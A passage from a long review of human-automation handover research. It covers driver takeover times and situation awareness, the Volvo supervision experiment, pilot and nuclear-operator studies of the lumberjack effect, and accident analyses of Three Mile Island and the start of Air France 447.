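Real distributions may have even longer tails. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when nothing was urgent. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish full distributions instead of averages. Published averages also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis can't show what time budget would be safe, since crashes may come from extremely rare cases such as a sleeping driver.

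### What lengthens or shortens a takeover

Many of the 129 studies compared two conditions directly. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
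| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Any takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the rest.

Holding a device delays a driver's takeover by about 37 metres at 28 metres a second, much more than looking at a mounted screen does. One experiment found that moving the arms from the task to the wheel took longer than perceiving and understanding the signal. A car maker could therefore save more time by showing films on a mounted screen than by redesigning the takeover alert. Conversations and memory tasks had no consistent effect on takeover time. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports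 a newer simulator experiment in which such tasks likewise mattered less than the hazard. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres around a moving pedestrian than around a crash that blocked the road.

The evidence on age is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Liang and colleagues' review describes one experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds and younger ones 3.6, and another in which age made no significant difference. Older people generally react more slowly, but they may compensate by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed in a game or film.

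The effect of the time budget creates a problem for designers. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton compared the four budgets that experimenters used most often:

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s |

Drivers use extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. If a designer tests a 3-second budget and people respond after 1.14 seconds because they can see they are about to crash, the result doesn't show that 3 seconds is enough. Zhang and colleagues advise engineers to give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors, rather than aim for a low average takeover time.

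*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each additional second of warning adds only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to drivers' takeover time, which leaves them 0.7 to 0.8 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

### Understanding takes longer than acting

Lu and colleagues measured how quickly people can take in a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated videos from the driver's seat of a car with working mirrors. The car was in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with four or six other cars around it. Each video lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Afterwards, participants placed cars on a top-down view of the road and marked each as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

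Participants needed different amounts of time for different kinds of information. They knew which lanes the cars were in about as well after 3 seconds as after 20. Their counts of the cars improved little after about 7 seconds, and their estimates of the cars' positions improved little after about 12. Their judgement of speeds was still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. This makes sense because a driver can see a car's position in one look but has to watch the car to judge its speed. Eye tracking fitted this explanation, as participants at first divided their attention about equally between the mirrors and the road, then looked around less and spent more time on the road ahead.

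Drivers may need less than 20 seconds to spot a dangerous speed difference. The other cars in the videos were at most 2.5 metres a second faster or slower than the participant's car. At that rate, a car 40 metres behind would need 16 seconds to catch up. A car closing in at 15 metres a second from the same distance would catch up in under 3 seconds, but its image would grow much faster, so people would probably notice it sooner.

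Drivers may also know more when they act than they can report afterwards. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, repeated the task with 32 students and added videos in which a car had stopped directly ahead. Before reconstructing the scene, participants had to choose whether to swerve left, swerve right, brake or do nothing. When a car blocked the left lane, they correctly chose right 90 times and wrongly chose left only 4 times. If they had been guessing, they would have chosen left far more often. Yet in 31% of the correct cases, they then omitted the blocking car from their reconstruction. They seem to have used the information and then forgotten it, so reconstructions probably understate what drivers know when they decide.

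Participants made the right decision about the stopped car 75% to 80% of the time after 3 to 9 seconds of video, but one second was too short. In the 1-second videos, the stopped car held their attention when they most needed to know what was beside and behind them. Only 10% were looking in the rear-view mirror at the end of the 1-second videos with a hazard, compared with 48% when there was no hazard.

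Drivers have to anticipate hazards they can't yet see, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues used a driving simulator to test how well people do this after taking back control. Some participants drove the whole way themselves. Others did a task inside the car for more than a minute, were told not to look at the road, and had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. The researchers tracked whether drivers looked at the place the danger might come from. Those who drove the whole way detected nearly 40% more hazards than those given 4 seconds. Drivers who resumed control needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as those who had never given it up.

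Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in a simulator study of 50 people who played a game on a tablet. Those warned 4 seconds before they had to drive looked at 29% of the hidden hazards, and those warned 6 seconds before looked at 47%.

Because these experiments don't rely on memory, they give better evidence than the reconstructions do that understanding lags behind action. An average driver travels 76 metres before starting to steer or brake, but a driver who needs 8 seconds to anticipate hidden hazards travels 224 metres before doing so. In between, the driver is in control of the car but may not think to look behind the parked van. However, the experiments measured only where people looked, and a person can look straight at a hazard without realizing that they need to act.

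### The Volvo experiment

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied 106 drivers in three test-track experiments for *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In two of the experiments, a total of 76 drivers faced an obstacle that the car would not avoid. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later used videos of these 76 drivers to time each reaction for *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

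The 76 participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 near Gothenburg and followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat helped to simulate highly reliable automation. Beforehand, the researchers told participants that they had to supervise this level 2 system and that it could not deal with everything, such as objects in the lane. Sixty had classroom training and the other 16 had written instructions. If participants looked away too long or too often, they got a message to watch the road. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

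After half an hour, the car came over a crest and an obstacle, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, became visible 206 metres ahead, about 11 seconds away. Three seconds later the leading car hid it from view, then suddenly changed lanes, making the obstacle fully visible again about 2.5 seconds before impact. The Volvo didn't brake or give any warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, seven never put their hands on the wheel, ten never started to steer and none braked.

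| Group | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Obstacle was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Holding the wheel made no visible difference, although groups this small could hide a moderate one. It didn't make people steer earlier either. Trust made a large difference. High-trust and low-trust drivers first showed surprise at about the same time, some 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, but the typical low-trust driver steered 1.9 seconds before reaching it and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 95% of those who crashed were watching the car approach the obstacle and said afterwards that they had expected it to act.

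The researchers asked about trust only after the event, which weakens this evidence, because a driver who has just hit a garbage bag has a good reason to say that they trusted the car. Still, several drivers looked at the obstacle and did nothing, as one would expect if they thought the car was in charge.

In Endsley's terms, these drivers had perceived the obstacle, but they misunderstood what the car would do and so projected the wrong outcome. They had received the correct information in training, but half an hour of smooth driving may have led them to believe otherwise, a danger Endsley described as the automation conundrum.

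If a regulator had required a camera to check that drivers' eyes were on the road, at least 20 of the 21 drivers who crashed would have met that requirement for the last two seconds before impact. Nine of the 21 were in the group that had to keep their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to look at the road can therefore rule out one cause of failure, but it can't establish that they are ready to act.

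Watching drivers' eyes is still useful. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, so a camera that measured attention over the whole drive could have identified many of them as at risk, though it would have missed the others. Counting how many drivers avoid an unannounced obstacle, as this experiment did, tests more directly whether they will intervene.

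Victor and colleagues concluded that a car should either not rely on the driver or leave the driver in no doubt that it only assists. The second option looks difficult, since explicit instructions and reminders had not worked for more than a quarter of the drivers. One possibility is to make the driver keep doing part of the steering, so that the car never seems to be driving itself.

Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a warning would have made people respond earlier. It probably would have, but a car can warn only about an obstacle it has detected. If its sensors don't detect the bag, the car won't brake or warn the driver.

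*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also found slow responses, as the Volvo experiment did. People who supervised a level 2 car made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people who drove manually, and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers had begun to adjust before the hazard forced them to.

### Warnings by sound, vibration and scent

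When a car detects that it needs help, a sound or vibration works better than a visual signal alone, which a driver looking at a phone can easily miss. Combining two kinds of signal saves a little more time. In an experiment summarized in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers who had been watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual signal, 2.23 seconds to a sound, and 1.97 seconds to both together. Adding vibration left the time practically unchanged at 1.95 seconds.

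According to Zhang and colleagues, warnings that indicate where the hazard is don't make drivers respond sooner on average. Such warnings might still help drivers respond correctly. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* argues that a warning may need to guide drivers' attention to a particular place as well as alert them. Takeover time alone would not reveal this benefit, because a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after 2 seconds scores better than one who chooses the empty lane after 3.

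Another approach is to keep drivers informed before they have to take over. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) had people play the game Fruit Ninja while a simulated car drove itself. Some wore or touched a device that vibrated in different patterns for different road and traffic situations. They answered more questions about the situation correctly than people without the device, looked up at the road less often, and seemed to do equally well at the game. Nobody had to take over, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra awareness would improve driving. Looking up less often could also be a drawback, because if the car misjudged the traffic, its vibrations would be wrong too and the driver would be less likely to notice.

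Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, combined a sound with peppermint spray after 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. In a pilot test, people noticed the smell about 3 seconds after the spray, which is longer than the average driver takes to respond to a warning. The researchers therefore also tried giving the cue to spray 3 seconds before the sound. Participants reported smelling the peppermint in only 2 of 8 such trials, compared with 8 of 13 when the cue came with the sound. Technical problems left 33 usable trials from 18 people, and the researchers describe the work as exploratory. At most, a scent might help prepare a tired driver for a warning, which would still have to be a sound.

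### How much time to add

Experimenters have most often given drivers 7 seconds to take back control. Liang and colleagues' review lists experiments with recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because researchers tested different times. Those who compare only 4 and 7 seconds, for example, can't find out whether 10 would be better. The suitable time also depends on speed, and in one experiment 7 seconds was suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

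Asking drivers to take over earlier is not always better, because a driver who sees an empty road may think the request is a false alarm and trust the system less, as happens with false alarms elsewhere. A car could instead give two warnings, the first telling the driver to prepare and the second to take over. The first would give the driver time to put down a phone and look around, without implying an emergency.

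Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose adjusting the time budget to the driver and the traffic:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver begins to act. Suppose the car predicts a takeover time of 2.5 seconds for an alert driver on a quiet road, and 4 seconds for one holding a phone in heavy traffic. With a buffer of 5.5 seconds, it would issue the takeover request 8 seconds ahead for the first driver and 9.5 seconds ahead for the second. At 28 metres a second, that is 224 and 266 metres.

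In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) used a driving simulator to look for the best buffer. Fifty-seven drivers each did nine takeovers at 100 km/h, with three amounts of traffic and three levels of a memory task. A crash blocked the lane, and the takeover request always came 7 seconds before the car would reach it. In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to colliding and felt that they had less time. This supports the idea that 7 seconds of warning can be too little on a busy road even if it is enough on an empty one. They found that buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds were associated with the safest and most comfortable takeovers.

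This result is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenters never varied the buffer themselves. With a fixed budget of 7 seconds, a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver responded within 1 to 2 seconds. Quick responders may have been better or more alert drivers, or may have faced an easier situation. If so, giving a slow responder the same buffer would not make them equally safe. In an experiment that offered buffers from 3 to 6 seconds, people preferred 4 seconds. A convincing test would randomly assign buffers to both quick and slow responders.

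An adaptive system also has to predict each driver's takeover time before it issues a warning. If it underestimated how long a drowsy driver needs, it would shorten the warning for the person who needs it most. Cameras can detect whether a driver is holding a phone or looking away, but Liang and colleagues regard measures of a driver's mental state as much less proven. The car must also detect the problem early enough to adjust the timing of the warning. This is possible for the end of a motorway section, which is on the map, but not for a crash that has just happened 150 metres ahead.

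### What simulators leave out

Most participants in these experiments knew that they would have to take over, and many did so repeatedly. Of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, 92 put the same people through more than one condition. Since people responded a second faster the second time, averages over many trials understate how long a driver who receives one request a year would take. People also respond about half a second faster when they can anticipate the request.

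Danger may have the opposite effect, since participants can't get hurt in a simulator and may feel less need to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Real takeover times could therefore be longer or shorter than the experimental ones, and takeovers that manufacturers have recorded on public roads do have different averages. Comparisons between conditions are more likely to carry over to real driving than the times themselves. For example, holding a phone probably slows people down in real cars too.

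Participants also tend to be young. Lu, Happee and de Winter note that in 46% of the experiments that reported age, the average age was 30 or younger. Universities can easily recruit students, but some of the students in Lu, Happee and de Winter's own experiment hadn't driven in the previous year. Very old drivers rarely take part, so the finding that age makes little difference may not hold for people over 80.

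The biggest difference between these experiments and everyday driving may be the time spent watching. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the request to take over came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took control. Samuel's participants had been away from the road for a little over a minute, and even the Volvo drivers for only half an hour. A motorway driver who has let the car drive for two hours a day for months may have lost both the alertness and the skill that Bainbridge worried about, and a single-afternoon experiment can't reproduce that loss.

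## Experiments with pilots and plant operators when automation fails

Airline pilots have worked with autopilots for years, so researchers can check them for the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. In 2014 Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots used on routine and non-routine flights, graded their performance, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

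The pilots' manual skills had lasted better than Bainbridge's argument suggests. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognizing instrument failures. Pilots whose minds often wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. That is only a correlation, and pilots who are less able to follow a flight may also be more easily distracted.

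In a larger experiment, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a pilot can lose some precision and still fly well enough to satisfy an examiner.

### Surprise and startle

Pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know which emergency is coming. In 2013 Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three abnormal events that airlines must train for. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly. They had learned the correct responses but had little practice in recognizing when to use them.

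Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) studied 20 airline pilots who had to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it.

Surprise is the reaction to an event that conflicts with what a person expects. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and it can happen even if the person soon understands the cause. Wayne Martin and colleagues (2016) startled 18 airline pilots with a fire alarm and a loud noise just before they had to break off a landing approach, and some began to climb noticeably late. A silent instrument failure may not startle a pilot but can cause confusion that lasts much longer.

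A company that tests its operators only in announced drills will overestimate how well they would handle a real failure. If the tank operators know that Tuesday's drill is a blocked outlet, they need much less time to notice and understand the problem than they would without warning.

### When the automation was doing more

How badly people cope with a failure may also depend on how much the automation was doing beforehand. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a car navigation task, in which participants chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They compared five arrangements:

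- The participant decided alone.
- The system made recommendations, and the participant decided.
- The system acted if the participant agreed.
- The system acted unless the participant vetoed its choice.
- The system decided alone.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide without it. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had made their own decisions throughout, and intermediate levels of automation did less harm. Participants under full automation had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

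Other researchers use finer scales. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army's air defence staff, reproduces a ten-step scale by Sheridan. At the lowest step the computer offers no help, and at the highest it acts alone and ignores the operator. A single scale doesn't distinguish between kinds of help, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four stages. At the tank, these might be measuring the level, calculating that the tank will be full in 20 minutes, recommending that the operator close the inlet, and closing it. The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later stage.

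Linda Onnasch, a psychologist in Berlin, and three colleagues, including Wickens, combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so in 2014 the team ranked the conditions in each experiment instead. They ranked them once by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and again by each outcome, counting two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which without ties is

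τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

An experiment that compares manual work, partial automation and full automation has three pairs of conditions. If people do significantly worse after a failure with each step up in automation, performance and automation are in opposite order in all three pairs, so τ is −1. The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
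|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The link with workload fell just short of statistical significance, and the other results varied a good deal. Situational awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, was unaffected in four and rose in two. The method uses only rankings, so it can't show whether a higher degree of automation delays an operator by two seconds or two minutes.

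The trade-off looked much steeper when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. For those experiments, the average τ for performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommended that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. The advice fits Endsley's idea that deciding keeps people engaged, but the evidence for the −0.90 average is limited. Of the six experiments that crossed this boundary, only two appear to have measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin group to which Onnasch belonged. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three automated aids.

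### Nuclear crews who did not fit the pattern

Most people in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson, an engineer in Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at the Halden project in Norway, counted only four experiments that used anyone else and saw little sign of the trade-off in them. They then looked for it among professionals.

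*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) analyses an experiment with eight crews of three licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. A computerized procedure system helped each crew test the plant's pressure relief valves. The system had four settings, from manual work to a high degree of automation, and each crew used all four in different versions of the scenario.

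During the test, which took about half an hour, one relief valve stuck open and the automatic procedure could not continue. The operators were supposed to stop the leak by closing a second valve, called a block valve. A new disturbance followed, and then an automatic reactor shutdown that used the relief valves again. The crew therefore had to deal with the stuck valve while other problems accumulated.

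The degree of automation did not significantly affect crews' workload or how fast or how well they responded to the failure. Awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. However, operators reported more difficulty working with the system and carrying out the procedure as the degree of automation rose.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe three other simulator studies. In a French study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This study is weak evidence about professionals because the presentation describes the participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another. In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed.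 The researchers screened 144 cases and found 17 in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop. Experts examined these 17 cases, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

In the remaining study, Jamieson and Skraaning had difficulty measuring the degree of automation itself. Experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation, and the researchers tried to confirm the classification by counting which controllers, protections and automatic programs were active and for how long. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. They also point to several airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that can't be ranked on a single scale. A rule about the degree of automation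 won't help to choose between two control rooms if nobody can say which is more automated.

### Did the automation fail?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that a valve had failed in the nuclear experiment but the procedure system had not. The lumberjack effect concerns help that disappears or turns out to be wrong. If a computer guides the tank operator through a blocked outlet and keeps working throughout, more guidance might well make the operator better at handling the blockage, but this would not show how the operator would manage if the guidance stopped.

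Skraaning and Jamieson answered in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers had defined failure too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, sets out three kinds of trouble that automation itself can cause:

| Kind | What happens | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation itself breaks down | The level controller loses power |
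| Systemic failure | The automation runs but receives bad data, hides a fault or works outside the conditions it was designed for | The controller opens the outlet valve wider and so hides a clog |
| Interaction breakdown | The design makes the automation hard to understand or direct | The controller enters a mode that the display doesn't show |

Experimenters have mostly studied a few simple kinds of failure. Dina Kanaan and Birsen Donmez sorted 93 failures from driving experiments by type and found that only two studies had used a systemic failure. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, designed a more realistic scenario for crews of the Airbus A330, whose fuel system normally needs almost no input from them. In their scenario, failures in the automation hide a more serious fault, so the crew can't just switch to manual control and carry on.

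Endsley rejects most of Jamieson and Skraaning's argument but agrees that the stuck valve was representative of many real automation failures. That seems right, since the automatic procedure had stopped and the crew had to work out why. Wickens and colleagues are also right that the valve failure differs from the failures studied in the meta-analysis. The nuclear result therefore limits how widely the lumberjack effect applies but does not refute it.

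Their objection to the awareness measure is more damaging. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with experts' opinions. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning chose this method to avoid interrupting the crews, but it measures something different from SAGAT, so the rise in awareness is poor evidence against the earlier experiments.

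Wickens and colleagues also questioned whether eight crews were enough. If the slowdown caused by automation varied from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the average slowdown would have to be at least about 70 seconds for a simple comparison of two settings to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding equivalent data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or performance. They put the power of this larger analysis at 94%, which makes a large effect unlikely, though the analysis could still have missed a small one.

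Another objection was that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both halves of a trade-off. Wickens and colleagues also thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight than the study gave them. Jamieson and Skraaning countered that people may complain about any unfamiliar system.

| | Most of the 18 experiments | The nuclear experiment with eight crews |
|---|---|---|
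| Participants | Students | Licensed operators in crews |
| Task | Simplified, often with several tasks at once | Realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator |
| What failed | The automatic aid | A valve, which halted the automatic procedure |
| Awareness measure | Questions about the situation, or errors | Ratings of importance afterwards |
| Effect of more automation after a failure | Worse on average | No significant difference |

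Because all of these differ at once, nobody can tell which explains the different results. Professionals may know the plant well enough to recover after being passive, or the procedure system may have kept them involved at every setting. Endsley also points to accidents with experienced crews, but accidents alone can't show whether less automation would have prevented more accidents than it caused.

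Studies that repeat failures may underestimate the problem, because people usually detect the first failure poorly and later ones better. Endsley argued that after the first scenario the nuclear crews would have expected another stuck valve. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews still varied widely in whether and when they thought of the block valve. Laboratory experiments often repeat failures too, like the driving experiments with repeated takeovers. A better test would give licensed crews a procedure system that worked for weeks and then, once, displayed an instruction to open the wrong valve.

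The dispute continues. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 study, still takes the lumberjack effect as its starting point. Skraaning's group has begun experiments in which single operators of a simulated small reactor face systemic failures, such as automatic systems that work against each other. IFE, the institute that hosts the Halden project, scheduled a talk on the second experiment for May 2025.

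### Giving people something to do

If passivity is the problem, one remedy is to give the task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 in a simulated flight task with three 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at catching the faults it missed. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for 10 minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never had the task back. The method worked about equally well whether everyone got the task back or only those who had been doing badly.

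This supports Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in each shift, at least as a way to keep people watching. The experiment took one afternoon, so it can't show how long the benefit would last in a control room or how often operators would need the practice. Handing control to the operator is also risky if they are busy or the process is unstable.

The other approach is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, compared many ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Having the computer carry out actions helped most in normal operation but hurt recovery when it failed. When the computer chose between options, people had higher awareness and lower workload. This is hard to reconcile with the steep drop Onnasch and colleagues found once automation began to choose,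 and suggests that the best division depends on the task.

Kaber also studied intermediate automation combined with periodic manual control, first in his dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, and later with Endsley. In their 2004 paper, intermediate automation improved awareness but not performance. Bakdash and colleagues found the same weak link between awareness and performance across many studies.

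Results from a simulated attack task were more encouraging. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. These pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task than pilots under full automation, and steered more accurately than pilots who did everything by hand. However, they gave up some steering accuracy compared with full automation.

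People may also prefer moderate automation. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), an experiment on working with a robot, errors fell with every increase in automation, but participants felt most absorbed and most in control at a moderate level. The experiment didn't test whether they would also recover better from a failure at that level, so a company that chose it for that reason would be accepting more everyday errors for an untested benefit.

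Onnasch and colleagues doubted that any middle level of automation avoids the trade-off, because each step up seemed to add some risk. NASA training slides on the lumberjack effect recommend showing the operator how the automation is working, which might reduce the harm while keeping the benefits. Endsley suggests that a clear display may be why the nuclear crews coped so well. Skraaning and Jamieson, who have also studied such displays, warn against expecting too much of them.

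In 2018 Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise handling aircraft failures. Half the pilots trained with a predictable sequence of failures, and the other half with varied failures that came without warning. In a later test with an unexpected problem, the pilots who had trained unpredictably were better at applying what they had learned. Airlines could adopt this training cheaply by using existing simulators and exercises and changing only the order of the failures and whether they are announced.

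Landman's group also tested a short drill in which surprised pilots calm down and observe before they decide. Pilots who had learned it made better decisions but were sometimes slower to take urgent actions. The drill is better suited to a problem that leaves a few minutes to think, like the blocked outlet, than to a stall close to the ground.

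## What accident investigations show

In real accidents, failures combine in ways nobody planned, whereas experimenters choose which failure to stage and stop before anybody gets hurt. Investigators can also establish what each instrument showed and when, if the recordings are good. Four accidents, in a nuclear plant, an airliner, a test car and a railway control centre, show how people lost track of an automatic system or misdirected it. For each, it helps to ask what the automation did, what people could see and hear, what they believed, how long they had and what would have corrected them.

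### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The automatic systems shut down the turbine and the reactor within seconds. A relief valve opened to let off steam from the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The valve should have closed almost at once, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

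| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject water |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators cut back the injection |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds closed valves on a separate backup water supply and opens them |
| About 15 minutes | The tank that collects water from the relief valve bursts its safety disc |
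| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a second valve behind the stuck one, which stops the leak |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restore a strong flow of injected water |

The control panel had a light for the relief valve. Engineers had connected it to the electrical signal that opened the valve, so when the light went out it showed only that the signal had ended. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

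Other readings contradicted the light, but each had a harmless explanation or was hard to see. The pipe behind the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the operators were used to a hot pipe. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main one. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind.

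The most damaging reading was the water level in the pressurizer, which was accurate. No gauge measured the water around the reactor core, so operators judged the amount from the pressurizer level. This works when the rest of the system is full of liquid. But with a hole at the top of the pressurizer and steam forming elsewhere, the level rose while the total amount of water fell. The operators' training had emphasized never letting the pressurizer fill completely, because it would then have no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure. They saw the level rising, concluded that there was too much water, and cut back the pumps that were replacing what the reactor had lost. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left those pumps running. Instead, about half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped from the plant.

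The operators had 142 minutes, a long time in a control room, but they spent most of it on a wrong diagnosis and may never have reached the right one. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the second valve, but that the crew tried it because they could think of nothing else. They then waited almost another hour before restoring full injection, although anyone who understood the leak would have known that the reactor was short of water.

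The simplest correction would have been a sensor on the valve itself. A more general one was to compare the pressure and temperature readings the operators already had. At the reactor's normal pressure, about 150 times that of the atmosphere, water boils at roughly 340°C. At 90 times atmospheric pressure, it boils at a little over 300°C, which was about the temperature of the water in the reactor. The pressure fell that far within minutes, so an operator who looked up the boiling point could have worked out that steam was forming outside the pressurizer and that the pressurizer level no longer showed how much water was in the reactor. After the accident, the NRC required plants to install both a direct indication of the valve's position and a display of the margin to boiling. The margin display works on the same principle as later ecological displays.

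### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

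| Time from disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects, and one co-pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1:37 | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 1:40 | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

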